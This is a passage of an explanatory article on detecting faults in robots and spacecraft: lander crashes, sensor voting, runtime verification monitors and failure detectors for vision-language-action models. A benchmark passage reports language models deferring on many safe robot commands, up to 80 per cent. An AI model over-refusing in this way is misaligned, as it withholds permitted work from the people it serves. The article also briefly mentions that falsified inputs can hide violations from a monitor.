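The actions were opposite, but the designers of both landers had assumed that a conflict would mean a broken range sensor. Assuming that the range sensor is always right would be just as risky. ispace's next lander, Resilience, crashed in 2025 because inaccurate readings from a faulty rangefinder made it brake too slowly, according to Payload, a space-industry news outlet.

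At Atlas crater, the laser measuring the distance to the ground and the IMU measuring the lander's motion may both have been working. The error was in the assumption used to compare their readings, that the ground below would stay roughly level. A search for the faulty part therefore has to include the maps and assumptions that the software uses to compare its sensors.

### Plausibility limits

The simplest remedy is to reject impossible values. Tolker-Nielsen lists several checks for future landers, including that altitude cannot be negative and cannot go from 3.7 km to below zero in one second. Either check would have caught Schiaparelli's error before the parachute came off, but neither would have shown whether the range or the attitude was wrong. Checking the attitude against the radar would have identified the attitude as the error. If the lander had been nearly upside down, as it had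 calculated, its radar would have pointed at the sky and received no echo from the ground. It was receiving echoes, so, as the board observed, the calculated attitude was impossible.

The software would then have needed another source of attitude. The board believed the radar could have supplied the lander's tilt from the vertical, and that a landing might still have been possible with the equipment on board.

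The filter that caused Hakuto-R's crash was a plausibility limit. A limit on sudden changes in altitude above the ground works if only the lander's own motion can change it, but it can also jump by 3 km when the lander flies over a cliff. The ESA board's recommended limit on altitude changes has the same weakness and could reject a correct reading near a Martian cliff.

Another limit, which ispace does not discuss, would have exposed Hakuto-R's error late in the descent. Once the estimated altitude reached zero, the lander should have touched the ground within seconds. When it didn't, the software could have concluded that the estimate was wrong. Recovery would still have been difficult. Descending the remaining 5 km at 1 m/s would have taken 83 minutes, so the lander would have had to drop quickly and brake again. Whether it could have done so depends on how much propellant was left.

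### Two sensors, three sensors and voting

If a robot carries two sensors of the same kind and they disagree, it has detected a fault but not identified it. With three, it can take the two that agree and reject the third. Antonante and colleagues adapt a result about networks of computers that test one another. If N components can each fail, and every test compares two of them, the number of simultaneous faults that the tests are guaranteed to identify is at most

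(N − 1) / 2

This gives zero for two sensors, one for three and two for five. There must also be enough comparisons, since a sensor that nothing is compared with could fail unnoticed. For three sensors A, B and C, the results look like this:

| Faulty sensors | A against B | A against C | B against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | pass | pass | pass |
| A | fail | fail | pass |
| B | fail | pass | fail |
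| C | pass | fail | fail |
| B and C, with the same wrong value | fail | fail | pass |

Each single fault produces a different pattern. But the bottom row has the same pattern as a fault in A, so a vote would reject A, the only working sensor.

Voting on numbers often means taking the middle value. If three sensors measure the robot's position as 12.1, 12.3 and 19.0 m, the average is 14.5 m, which is more than 2 m from every reading, but the middle value is 12.3 m. Even if the third sensor read 1,000 m, the middle value would still be 12.3 m.

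Neither inquiry determined what spare sensors would have done, but the physics is fairly clear. On Hakuto-R, two more lasers would have measured the same 3 km rise. Three lasers are very unlikely to fail in the same way at once, so a vote among them would have shown that the original was working. Agreement from one spare laser would have been nearly as convincing.

Schiaparelli's radar had two electronic units, but the lander had only one IMU. The project had replaced redundant electronics with a single set because it was short of money. Two more IMUs of the same model would not have helped. Every part of a rigid body rotates at the same rate, so all three would have saturated together and given the same attitude, wrong by 165 degrees. An IMU with a wider measuring range would have given a different reading. The follow-up mission was to carry two IMUs of a different model, and the board recommended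 checking their saturation limits and making full use of both units.

### When one cause affects several sensors

In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several components meant to back each other up. The *Interim Report* (2015) from the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators, describes such a failure on an Airbus A321 that took off from Bilbao on 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board.

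The aircraft had three sensors for its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wings stall, so the flight computers push the nose down when the angle passes a threshold. During the climb, two of the sensors froze at about 4.5 degrees. The threshold falls as the aircraft speeds up, and it had fallen to 4.2 degrees when the co-pilot switched off the autopilot. The computers immediately pushed the nose down, although the aircraft was not close to a stall. It was soon descending at about 20 m/s while the co-pilot pulled back on the stick.

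The computers rejected any sensor whose value was too far from the average of all three. When two sensors are frozen at the same value, the working sensor is always twice as far from the average as they are. If the frozen sensors read 4.5 degrees and the working one reads 2.0, the average is 3.7, so the frozen sensors are 0.8 degrees from it and the working sensor is 1.7 degrees from it. About a minute after the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the computers rejected the working sensor.

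A fault message also named the third sensor, and technicians on the ground suggested switching off its data unit if necessary. The crew did, but nothing changed. The technicians then looked at the values from all three sensors and suspected that the other two had frozen. The crew switched off the data unit for one of the frozen sensors, which left the computers with too few accepted sensors to apply the protection, and the aircraft handled normally again. By then the pilots had been pulling back on the stick for nearly an hour. Airbus later told crews to respond to this fault by switching off two of the three data units, and the European aviation regulator issued a directive on replacing the sensors (EASA, 2015).

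Frozen sensors can also stop a protection from working when it is needed. Flight Safety Foundation summarises the French investigation into an Airbus A320 that crashed near Perpignan in 2008, killing all seven people on board. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed the aircraft without properly covering its angle-of-attack sensors. Water entered at least two of the three and froze at altitude, which fixed their readings at ordinary cruising angles. The crew later slowed the aircraft at low altitude to check that the stall protection would activate, but it did not. The third sensor triggered a stall warning, but the crew lost control.

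Adding more sensors does little to protect against a cause that makes them all fail together. Suppose each of three sensors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a flight. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail is about 3 in a million. If one failure in twenty instead comes from a cause that affects all the sensors, such as a careless rinse, that chance rises to about 53 in a million, and the shared cause accounts for 50 of those. With five sensors, the chance of losing the majority would still be about 50 in a million.

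Antonante and colleagues describe one method that looks for the smallest set of faults that could explain the test results. This is reasonable when faults are independent, but on the A321 it would also have identified the working sensor as faulty, because that explanation requires one fault rather than two. Their probabilistic method learns from past failures how reliable each test is, which helps with a shared fault only if those failures include it.

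### Comparing different sensors through physics

A better defence is to calculate the same quantity from sensors that work differently. In still air with the wings level, an aircraft's angle of attack is its pitch minus the angle of its flight path:

angle of attack = pitch − flight-path angle

The BFU's figures allow a rough check of the angle of attack. When the captain took over, the nose was 3.5 degrees below the horizon and the aircraft was descending at about 20 m/s. At roughly 220 m/s, its path sloped down at about 5.3 degrees, so the angle of attack was about −3.5 − (−5.3) = 1.8 degrees, less than half of what the frozen sensors showed. The calculation is too crude to fly by, since wind and banking would both affect it, but it is accurate enough to show that the two sensors that agreed were wrong.

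Schiaparelli's investigators used a similar method. The IMU sat away from the lander's centre of gravity, so rotation also affected its accelerometers. The investigators reconstructed the rotation from the accelerometer readings and confirmed that the rotation sensors had been working. Software that made this comparison during the descent might have detected that the lander was swinging back and forth while its calculated attitude kept turning one way. The investigators did not report whether the method would have been precise enough in flight. The accelerometers also shared a unit with the rotation sensors, so a power failure would have disabled both.

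For Hakuto-R, the missing physical relation was that the lander's altitude above the ground equals its height above a fixed level minus the height of the terrain. With a terrain map, the software could have predicted that the altitude would rise by about 3 km at the rim, and the laser reading would have matched. To predict when the lander would cross the rim, the software would have needed a sufficiently accurate estimate of its horizontal position. According to Payload, neither of ispace's first two landers had a visual sensor to judge its distance from the surface.

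### Keeping several explanations open

The software on both landers selected one explanation and did not revise it. It could instead have tracked several possible explanations and updated their probabilities with each new reading. For Hakuto-R, suppose the designers had considered a broken laser ten times as likely as an unexpected cliff. After the lander crossed the rim, altitude readings from a working laser would fall at the same rate as the lander's measured descent. Suppose readings from a broken laser would match by chance one time in ten.

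| Matching readings since the jump | Odds of broken laser to cliff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 2 | 1 to 10 |
| 3 | 1 to 100 |

These numbers are invented, and they assume that each match is independent. A laser that suddenly developed a constant error of 3 km would also pass every time, and only a map or another sensor could rule that out. But the software blocked the laser after the jump, so later readings could not affect its conclusion. A filter that kept comparing the readings without using them for control would have preserved that evidence.

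Listing the possible explanations might have been enough to stop Schiaparelli from releasing its parachute when it did. If the radar was wrong, the altitude was unknown, and if the attitude estimate was wrong, the lander was several kilometres up. Neither explanation implied that the lander was below the surface, so neither justified the release.

Sometimes the right action depends on which explanation is true. If Hakuto-R's laser had been broken, the lander would have been near the ground and right to slow to 1 m/s. It was actually 5 km up, so slowing that much wasted its propellant. A robot on a pavement can usually stop and collect more evidence, but a lander has to decide before its propellant runs out.

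### Faults that no reading can reveal

Some faults never produce a reading that distinguishes them from normal operation. In 1995, Sampath and others defined a fault as diagnosable if it can always be detected within a limited number of events after it occurs, whatever those events are. Detection requires that every sequence of events that fits the observations includes the fault. If even one possible sequence after the fault can look normal indefinitely, the fault is undiagnosable.

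*Failure Diagnosis Using Discrete-Event Models* (Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues, 1996) applies the idea to a heating system with a pump, a valve, a pressure sensor and a flow sensor. Suppose the controller always runs the same four steps and the pump works.

| Step | Healthy valve | Valve stuck closed | Valve stuck open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the valve | No pressure, no flow | No pressure, no flow | No pressure, no flow |
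| Start the pump | Pressure, flow | Pressure, no flow | Pressure, flow |
| Stop the pump | No pressure, no flow | No pressure, no flow | No pressure, no flow |
| Close the valve | No pressure, no flow | No pressure, no flow | No pressure, no flow |

The controller can detect a valve that is stuck closed the next time the pump starts, but a valve that is stuck open gives the same readings as a healthy one at every step of the cycle. More accurate sensors of the same kind would not reveal this fault. The controller could find it by changing the procedure to command the valve closed and then briefly run the pump. A healthy valve would give pressure without flow, while a stuck-open valve would give both.

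Whether a fault is diagnosable also depends on what else can fail. If the pump breaks down and stays off, there is no pressure or flow whether the valve is open or closed, so a valve that is stuck closed may never be detected. Sampath and colleagues therefore also use a weaker definition of diagnosability, which requires a diagnosis only after certain events that might reveal the fault, such as a command to open the valve.

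A program called a diagnoser carries out the diagnosis. After each command or change in a sensor reading, it lists every state the system could be in and the faults that would have led there. If all the remaining possibilities include the same fault, the diagnoser has identified it. Engineers can also analyse the diagnoser before building the system to find out which faults it could never identify. The diagnosis can fail if the model of the system is wrong or incomplete. For example, if a model of Hakuto-R had left out cliffs, the diagnoser would not have listed a cliff as a possible explanation.

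The delivery robot that matched each bollard to its neighbour on the map cannot diagnose its error if the row of bollards forms a closed loop. On a straight row, it can detect the error at the end, where the map shows one more bollard than the robot can find. With 40 bollards left at 1.5 m spacing, the robot would get there after 60 m, or 40 seconds at 1.5 m/s. If it comes to a road crossing after 20 seconds, it will stop in the wrong place, even though it could diagnose the error 20 seconds later.

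## Checking safety rules while the robot runs

A robot can break a safety rule while all its sensors and estimates are correct, for example by passing a pedestrian too fast. Runtime verification can catch this. An engineer writes the rule in a formal language, and a program translates it into a monitor, which reads the robot's data during operation and reports whether the robot has broken the rule. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, contrasts this with model checking, which examines every possible run of a model in advance. A monitor examines only the run in progress, so it also works on a robot whose software engineers can't inspect.

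### From a sentence to a monitor

Suppose the delivery robot has to obey this rule: if a person is within 1 m, speed must fall below 0.25 m/s within 0.5 s. With d for the distance to the nearest person and v for the robot's speed, the rule becomes

always (if d < 1, then within 0.5 s: v < 0.25)

Engineers usually write such rules in linear temporal logic, which has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) shows how to turn a rule into a small state machine automatically, both in this logic and in a timed version that can express deadlines. The monitor for this rule needs three states and a clock.

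| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A person is within 1 m and speed is 0.25 m/s or more | Counting, with the clock at zero |
| Counting | Speed falls below 0.25 m/s | Clear |
| Counting | The clock reaches 0.5 s and speed is still 0.25 m/s or more | Violated |
| Violated | Any | Violated |

Now a person steps out from behind a van, 0.9 m ahead of the robot, which is travelling at 1.5 m/s. As in the earlier example, the brakes take 0.1 s to engage and then slow the robot at 3 m/s².

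| Clock | Distance | Speed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 0.90 m | 1.5 m/s | Not yet decided |
| 0.1 s | 0.75 m | 1.5 m/s | Not yet decided |
| 0.2 s | 0.62 m | 1.2 m/s | Not yet decided |
| 0.3 s | 0.51 m | 0.9 m/s | Not yet decided |
| 0.4 s | 0.44 m | 0.6 m/s | Not yet decided |
| 0.5 s | 0.39 m | 0.3 m/s | Violated |

The robot broke the rule even though it braked at once, because slowing from 1.5 m/s to 0.25 m/s takes 0.1 + (1.5 − 0.25) / 3 = 0.52 s.

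Writing the rule formally also shows where its wording allows or requires behavior the engineer probably didn't intend. Each dip below 0.25 m/s resets the clock, so the robot could speed up right beside the person without breaking the rule, as long as it slowed for an instant every half second. The robot must also slow down even if the person steps back after 0.2 s, because nothing in the rule cancels that obligation.

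### Satisfied, violated or not yet decided

A monitor needs the verdict "not yet decided" because it has only the beginning of a run to check. Bauer and colleagues define three verdicts. The rule is violated if no continuation of the run could satisfy it, and satisfied if every continuation would. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive, or "not yet decided". With only two verdicts, the monitor would have to label the run at 0.4 s correct or faulty before either was established.

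Which verdicts a monitor can ever reach depends on the form of the rule.

| Rule | Can a finite run break it? | Can a finite run settle it as satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| Always slow down near people | Yes | No |
| Do not drive until the self-test has finished | Yes | Yes |
| Reach the charger at some point | No | Yes |
| Return to the charger again and again | No | No |

The monitor can never give the speed rule the verdict "satisfied", because the robot could still break the rule the next time someone steps out. A year without a violation is evidence about the robot's behaviour, but the verdict is still "not yet decided".

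No monitor can settle the last rule in the table, because every finite history can continue in a way that satisfies the rule or in a way that breaks it. A robot that has returned to its charger a thousand times might never return again, and one that has been away for a month might start returning daily. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) calls a history that does settle a rule a "definitive prefix", and this rule has none. Such rules are common in written specifications. Bauer and colleagues generated monitors for 97 rules from a public collection of software specifications, and 43 of the monitors (44 by a later count in the same paper) had a single state that always outputs "inconclusive". An engineer can make the charger rule checkable by adding a deadline, such as "return at least every four hours", but this changes the rule, and a robot delayed by a harmless traffic jam would break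 the new one.

"Every continuation" also includes physically impossible ones. The violation was predictable from the robot's braking limits as soon as the person appeared, but the monitor didn't report it then because it allowed for the robot slowing from 1.5 to 0.2 m/s instantly. Bollig's monitors consider only the runs that a model of the system permits. With a model of the brakes, such a monitor would report the violation half a second earlier, but its verdict would be reliable only if the model were accurate.

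### When the distance itself is uncertain

In the examples so far, the distance to the person was known, and the only uncertainty was about what would happen next. Now suppose the scanner measures 1.1 m, give or take 0.3 m. The person is somewhere between 0.8 and 1.4 m away, so the rule may or may not apply now. Waiting will show whether the robot slows down in time, but not how far away the person was when the scanner took that reading.

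The designer can treat a possible breach as a breach, or let the robot continue until a breach is certain.

| | Treat "unknown" as unsafe | Continue until certain |
|---|---|---|
| The clock starts when the measured distance falls below | 1.3 m | 0.7 m |
| True distance at that moment | 1.0 to 1.6 m | 0.4 to 1.0 m |
| Resulting mistake | Slows down for people who are far enough away | Keeps its speed beside people who are too close |

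At 1.5 m/s the robot covers the 0.6 m between the two thresholds in 0.4 s, which uses up most of the time that the rule allows. The cautious policy is better for this rule, since slowing down delays the robot by only a few seconds, while a person it hits may lose a leg. The choice is less clear when the cautious action is itself dangerous, such as stopping on a tram track.

A monitor can also report the two kinds of doubt separately. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) proposes six verdicts. One means that the rule's truth will stay undefined whatever happens next, and another means that the outcome is unknown but can no longer be a violation. The difference matters to an operator because waiting can resolve an undecided deadline but not a blocked sensor.

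Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, measured the drawbacks of both policies in a related setting. They gave 230 written commands to five systems that decide whether a robot should carry out a command. Two of the systems, SELP and RoboGuard, apply rules written in advance and can only accept or reject a command. The other three can also defer, meaning they ask a person for more information.

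| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SELP | 85.5% | 26% |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% |
| GPT-4o, a language model | 51.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model | 12.0% | 0% |
| SafeGate, the team's own system | 92.8% | 0% |

The two language models avoided every unsafe command by deferring often, including on 48 and 80 per cent of the safe ones. SafeGate looks best in both columns, but it deferred on only 28 per cent of the ambiguous commands, compared with 91 per cent for GPT-4o. The team also wrote SafeGate's initial hazard library and supplied the benchmark. The figures are for commands checked before the robot moves, so they show that both errors can be large, but not how large they would be for a monitor that runs while the robot is operating.

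### Monitors that come with a proof

A monitor is a program and can contain bugs, so some researchers prove its logic correct. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis did this in *Safe-ROS* (2025) for a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear facilities. Their monitor enforces a single rule, that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. If the shortest distance in any laser scan is below 5 cm, the monitor sends a stop signal to a small program between the navigation software and the motors. That program replaces every speed command with zero until the signals end.

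A model checker explored every run of the monitor's decision program and confirmed that whenever the program's internal record contains "too close", the record eventually contains "stopped". A second proof, on a simplified model of the program that sends speeds to the motors, confirmed that a stop request always yields a speed of zero. The researchers sent a simulated robot around three inspection points, and the navigation software repeatedly brought it close enough to obstacles to trigger the monitor. In the laboratory, they moved obstacles around while the real robot drove, and it stopped every time it detected one within the limit.

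The model checker cannot express deadlines, so the proof replaces the rule's "immediately" with "eventually". A robot that hit a wall and stopped a minute later would satisfy this weaker version. The delivery robot's brakes can stop it within 5 cm only at speeds below about 0.32 m/s, but the proof does not include speed. Benjumea and colleagues also lacked the resources to give the monitor its own laser scanner and computer, so it shares them with the navigation software. If the scanner misses an obstacle, neither the monitor nor the navigation software will detect it.

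*LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) presents a monitor for robots that work beside people in a factory. Rashid wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The proofs that the monitor's decisions are correct go further than those in Safe-ROS because they apply to the monitor's actual code, not to a simplified model of it.

The monitor receives a state s, which contains the distance to the person, the robot's speed, the contact force, whether a person is present, whether there is an emergency signal, and the operating mode. It compares these with a set of limits c and classifies the risk as safe, warning, danger or emergency. It then chooses the mildest action permitted at that level: continue, slow down, make a protective stop or make an emergency stop. One of the theorems is that for every c and every s,

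if action(c, s) = continue, then risk(c, s) = safe

This covers every possible state, including those no test would reach. Other theorems show that the monitor never chooses a forbidden action or one harsher than necessary.

In the theorem, "safe" is a label that the monitor computes from the state s. If a person is standing 0.4 m from the robot and the camera fails to detect them, s records that nobody is present. The monitor then labels the state "safe" and the robot continues at normal speed, but the theorem is still true. Rashid explicitly leaves the collection of sensor data and the choice of limits outside the proof. A proof like this rules out mistakes in the monitor's decision logic, but not wrong inputs such as Schiaparelli's altitude.

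LeanSafeHRC could not enforce the example rule either. It checks each state without reference to earlier ones, so it cannot measure 0.5 s. It gave the expected result in all seven software scenarios used to evaluate it, but Rashid has not yet connected it to a robot.

### Warning before a rule is broken

The monitor for the speed rule reported its result when the robot was 39 cm from the person, which was too late for a useful warning. The highest speed from which the robot can slow down in time is 1.45 m/s, so it can always meet the deadline if it stays below that speed wherever someone might step out. This speed limit is an invariant, a condition that should hold at every moment. Checking it gives a warning before anyone is near the robot.

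Nenchev and Sotiriadis (2026), in *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance*, apply the idea to a robot that patrols an area. The software assigns each part of the area an uncertainty, which shrinks while the robot observes that part and grows otherwise. No uncertainty may exceed a set limit. In their introductory example, the limit is 4, uncertainty grows by up to 15 per cent per second, and the robot moves at up to 0.6 m/s along each axis. If a part's uncertainty is 3, it can reach 3.45, 3.97 and then 4.56 over the next three seconds. A robot that is 2 m from the nearest point where it could observe that part needs more than three seconds to get there, so in the worst case it will break the rule, even though the uncertainty is currently well below the limit.

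Their monitor does this using a set of states computed in advance from a model of the robot. While the robot behaves as the model predicts, its state stays inside the set, so the monitor treats leaving the set as a warning. Computing one set for the whole area quickly becomes impractical. For an area with only two parts, it took 3,319 seconds, while computing a separate set for each part took 2.4 and 3.4 seconds. Nenchev and Sotiriadis prove that checking all the separate sets gives the same answer as checking the large one, provided that the uncertainty of one part does not affect another, as it would if smoke drifted between parts of a forest.

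They tested the monitor on a 5 kg robot in a labyrinth with ten parts, using a faulty patrol that loitered and neglected two of them. The monitor raised the alarm before either part crossed its limit, identified the right parts and gave no false alerts. Each check took 0.3 milliseconds. Three trials per configuration are too few to estimate how often false alerts would occur over months of patrols. The monitor relies on measured values, so an attacker who falsifies them can hide a violation. When noise makes the verdict switch back and forth near the edge of the set, the researchers suggest adding a margin or waiting for several readings outside it.

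### Monitoring the designer's assumptions

Any argument that a robot is safe rests on assumptions, and these can fail while the robot is still obeying every rule. Aniculaesei, Arnsberger and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, give a simple case. They verified a model of a service robot that always comes to a standstill before it meets an obstacle, on the assumption that obstacles move at no more than 0.2 m/s. The robot starts to brake when the gap shrinks to

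robot's braking distance + (0.2 × braking time) + buffer

If an obstacle approaches at 0.25 m/s and the robot needs two seconds to brake, the obstacle covers 10 cm more than the formula allows for. If the buffer is smaller than 10 cm, the robot may still be moving when they meet. The monitor therefore measures the obstacle's speed and makes the robot brake as soon as that speed exceeds the assumed value. The proof of safety no longer applies at that point, even though no collision has occurred and the robot has broken no rule.

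The delivery robot could use the same approach. At 1.4 m/s on dry paving, it needs 0.48 s to slow to 0.25 m/s, which meets the deadline. On wet paving, its brakes might manage only 2 m/s², and it would then need 0.68 s. A monitor that compares expected with actual deceleration can detect the weaker braking during any ordinary stop, even with nobody nearby, and lower the robot's top speed. It should measure actual deceleration with an accelerometer, because wheel sensors would read zero speed if the wheels locked while the robot was still sliding.

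Gautam, Whiting and colleagues extend this to all the assumptions a designer can list, in a method they call assumption-alignment tracking (*A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits*, 2022). Their simulated robot had to find its way through a maze to a charger while more than twenty small programs checked assumptions such as "the camera image has little noise", "the robot drives straight" and "there is a path to the charger". They disturbed the camera and the wheels in 41 runs in each of four mazes. The more violations the programs found per unit of time, the longer the robot took, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89.

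They also used the checkers to predict whether the robot would arrive on time, training the predictor on two mazes and testing it on the other two. Early in a run, the checkers predicted success better than the robot's progress did, because camera noise can be measured before it causes a detour. Progress became a strong predictor later, and combining the two worked best overall. The experiment covered only delays in simulation and did not test whether the same checks would predict collisions.

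Checking the assumptions and making the predictions took over 2,700 lines of code, compared with 1,100 for everything the robot does. Gautam and colleagues found that some subsets of the checkers worked nearly as well as the full set, and that the sensor checks were useful relative to the effort they took. They left out one assumption, that the camera was in its expected position, because it was too difficult to check.

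### Rules that nobody wrote down

All these monitors depend on someone having stated the rule or assumption they check. Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues (2021) report in *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems* that their group at Carnegie Mellon University tested more than 25 autonomous systems over ten years by feeding them corrupted messages. Most of the systems had no safety specification that a tester could check. One system, an unmanned ground vehicle, had concrete rules, and 22 of its 27 bugs showed up only as violations of those rules. A test that looked only for crashes would have missed those 22 bugs.

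For the other systems, the testers derived rules from manuals and from normal behaviour. For instance, if a component normally sends a message at regular intervals, a gap three times as long as the longest normal one is suspicious. In the ground vehicle, a limit estimated this way led the testers to possible infinite loops. Across four open-source robots, derived rules exposed 9 of 34 bugs. This approach cannot find a danger that is part of normal behaviour and absent from the manual.

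Even an obvious rule, such as a speed limit, is easy to write incorrectly. The drone software ArduPilot kept the speed along each of two axes within the limit, but the drone's overall speed exceeded it. With a limit of 5 m/s, a drone moving at 4 m/s along both axes is flying at 5.7 m/s. Several systems also broke their speed limits after receiving a negative number or "not a number", the special value for an undefined result. A check that only rejects speeds greater than 5 accepts both, because −20 is not greater than 5 and testing whether an undefined value is greater than 5 always returns false. Similarly, a proximity monitor that looks for distances below 1 m would treat an undefined distance as nobody being near.

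Obi and colleagues tested robot safety checks on hazards that no rule mentions. In 30 simulated household scenarios, all hazardous, RoboGuard, which uses prewritten rules, allowed 28. SELP, which extracts its constraints from the wording of the command, accepted all ten scenarios where the danger came from missing information. For example, "Bring the bottle to the person" breaks no constraint if nobody has specified what is in the bottle. SafeGate blocked all 30. It uses a language model to list possible hazards, then searches its library for a matching template. If it finds none, it withholds permission and prompts the user to write one. It does not run this check on hazards that the language model leaves off the list.

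## Detecting failure in robots controlled by neural networks

The checks described so far all need a named quantity, such as a position, a speed or the distance to a person. A robot controlled by a vision-language-action model (VLA) has few of these. A VLA is a large neural network that computes the robot's next movements directly from camera images, a written instruction such as "put the cup in the box" and the current positions of the robot's joints. Developers usually start with a network trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks.

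Many VLAs plan in short sequences of actions called action chunks. In experiments in *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026), π0, a widely used VLA, planned 50 steps ahead. The robot carried out the first five, and then π0 planned again from new images.

A VLA has no variable for the cup's position or for whether the gripper is holding it. Its hidden activations, the thousands of numbers it computes between the images and the movements, may contain this information, but no engineer has assigned a meaning to any of them. Unlike a Kalman filter, a VLA also does not predict its next sensor reading, so a residual test has no prediction to check. Engineers can still test the joint sensors this way, but every joint may be in the right position while the arm lowers an empty gripper into the box.

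*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent vision-language-action models (VLAs) have success rates of 80 to 90 per cent on tasks from their training and 30 to 60 per cent on new ones.

### Signals that can replace the residual

A network is more likely to fail on inputs unlike those in its training data, so one option is to measure how unfamiliar the current situation is. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, do this with the activations in the network's last layer. For a single activation f, the score is

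d = (f − μ)² / σ²

where μ is the average of that activation over the training data and σ² is its variance. The formula has the same form as the residual test, with the training average in place of the filter's prediction. If an activation averaged 2.0 in training with a standard deviation of 0.5, and it is now 4.0, the score is 16. The full version, called the Mahalanobis distance, combines all the activations and allows for correlations between them.

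Another measure of unfamiliarity is random network distillation (RND). A small network learns from familiar inputs to imitate a second network whose weights are random and fixed. The score is the mismatch between their outputs, which tends to be larger on unfamiliar inputs. Both methods can give false alarms, because an unfamiliar situation may be harmless. A robot that has only practised with green cups may pick up a black one without difficulty.

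The second detector in VLA-FAIL compares successive plans. Because the robot carries out only the beginning of each plan, the rest overlaps with the next one. Suppose the old and new plans give these gripper positions, in centimetres, for the same three moments:

| | Old plan | New plan, steady robot | New plan, erratic robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First moment | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Second moment | 12 | 12 | 8 |
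| Third moment | 14 | 15 | 6 |
| Average difference from old plan | | 0.33 | 4 |
| Range of movement in new plan | | 5 | 4 |
| Score (difference / range) | | 0.07 | 1.0 |

Dividing by the range makes the same mismatch count for more during slow, precise movements. Seligmann and colleagues then average the score over recent plans, since a robot may have a good reason to change its plan once.

*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) measures disagreement between slightly different versions of one network. The method makes four copies of the VLA, adds small random changes to some of each copy's weights, and gives the copies and the original the same input. The robot follows the original's plan, and the variance among the five plans is the failure score. If the training data clearly determined the right movement, small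 changes to the weights should hardly alter the plan. Comparing several plans from the unchanged network is less informative, because they may differ only in which of two equally good routes they take around an obstacle.

A detector can also use a separate model to analyze the camera images, without using the VLA's internal numbers. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) built *ReAP* from two such parts. One estimates from the current images how likely the robot is to fail. The other uses the images and the planned movements to predict how the first part will represent the scene after the robot has moved, and estimates the risk from that prediction. The alarm sounds if either estimate is too high, so it can come before the robot starts a bad movement.

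### From hidden activations to an alarm

Gu and colleagues instead train a small network, called SAFE, to recognise failure in the VLA's own activations. Each time the VLA plans, SAFE takes the activations from the last layer, just before the VLA turns them into movements, and combines them into one list of numbers, e. A network with only two layers, g, converts that list into a number between 0 and 1. The failure score is the running total:

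s = g(e₁) + g(e₂) + … + g(eₜ)

An alarm sounds when the score s exceeds a threshold that changes during the run, because s grows even in a normal run. Suppose g gives 0.1 at each step of a normal run, and the threshold is 3 + 0.1t at step t. A robot behaves normally for 30 steps, which brings its score to 3, and then drops the cup. From then on g gives 0.8 per step. At step 34 the score is 6.2 and the threshold is 6.4. At step 35 the score is 7.0 and the threshold is 6.5, so the alarm sounds five steps after the cup fell.

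SAFE is trained on recorded robot runs, with each whole run labelled a success or a failure. Training pushes the score up at every step of a failed run and down at every step of a successful one. Labelling whole runs saves a lot of work, because nobody has to mark when each failure began, but it also labels the normal start of a failed run as failure. Training takes under a minute, and SAFE adds less than a millisecond to each planning step.

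For the real-robot test, a Franka arm controlled by the VLA π0-FAST attempted 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth. The researchers collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each task, 780 in total. They trained SAFE on ten tasks and held back three, repeating this with five different random divisions. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. SAFE reached 86.8 per cent on new runs of the tasks it was trained on, but only 64.2 per cent on the tasks held back. The best alternative reached 60.3 per cent on the tasks held back.

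In simulation, SAFE averaged 78.0 per cent on tasks held out of training. Gu and colleagues suspect that failures were more varied on the real robot. In some simulations, activations from failed runs of different tasks clustered in one region, but those from the real robot did not.

Simulated tests of this kind can easily make a detector look better than it is. In the benchmark LIBERO, a run ends when the robot succeeds and otherwise continues to a time limit, so failed runs always last longest and a detector that only counted seconds would score perfectly. Gu and colleagues therefore compared scores at the same time step for all runs of a task. Even so, on one simulated benchmark SAFE flagged 40 per cent of the failures after just one step. The arm had barely moved, so these alarms could hardly be responses to a mistake. They more likely reflect starting scenes in which that VLA tends to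 fail. Such alarms are useful as forecasts, but they do not show that SAFE can detect a mistake during a run, such as a dropped cup.

### What a conformal threshold guarantees

A score needs a threshold, and all five of the detectors above set theirs by conformal prediction or a close relative of it, using scores from past successful runs. Suppose engineers record 99 successful runs, note the highest failure score in each, and sort the 99 numbers. With a false-alarm target of 5 per cent, the position of the threshold in the sorted list is

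(99 + 1) × (1 − 0.05) = 95

so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If the next successful run is like the earlier ones, its highest score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places before, between or after the 99 sorted scores. Five of those places lie above the threshold, which gives a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. This argument needs no bell curve and no understanding of the network.

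The guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that gave every run a random score would meet the 5 per cent target exactly but miss 95 per cent of failures. The calculation does not use failed runs, so the number of misses depends on how well the score separates failures from successes.

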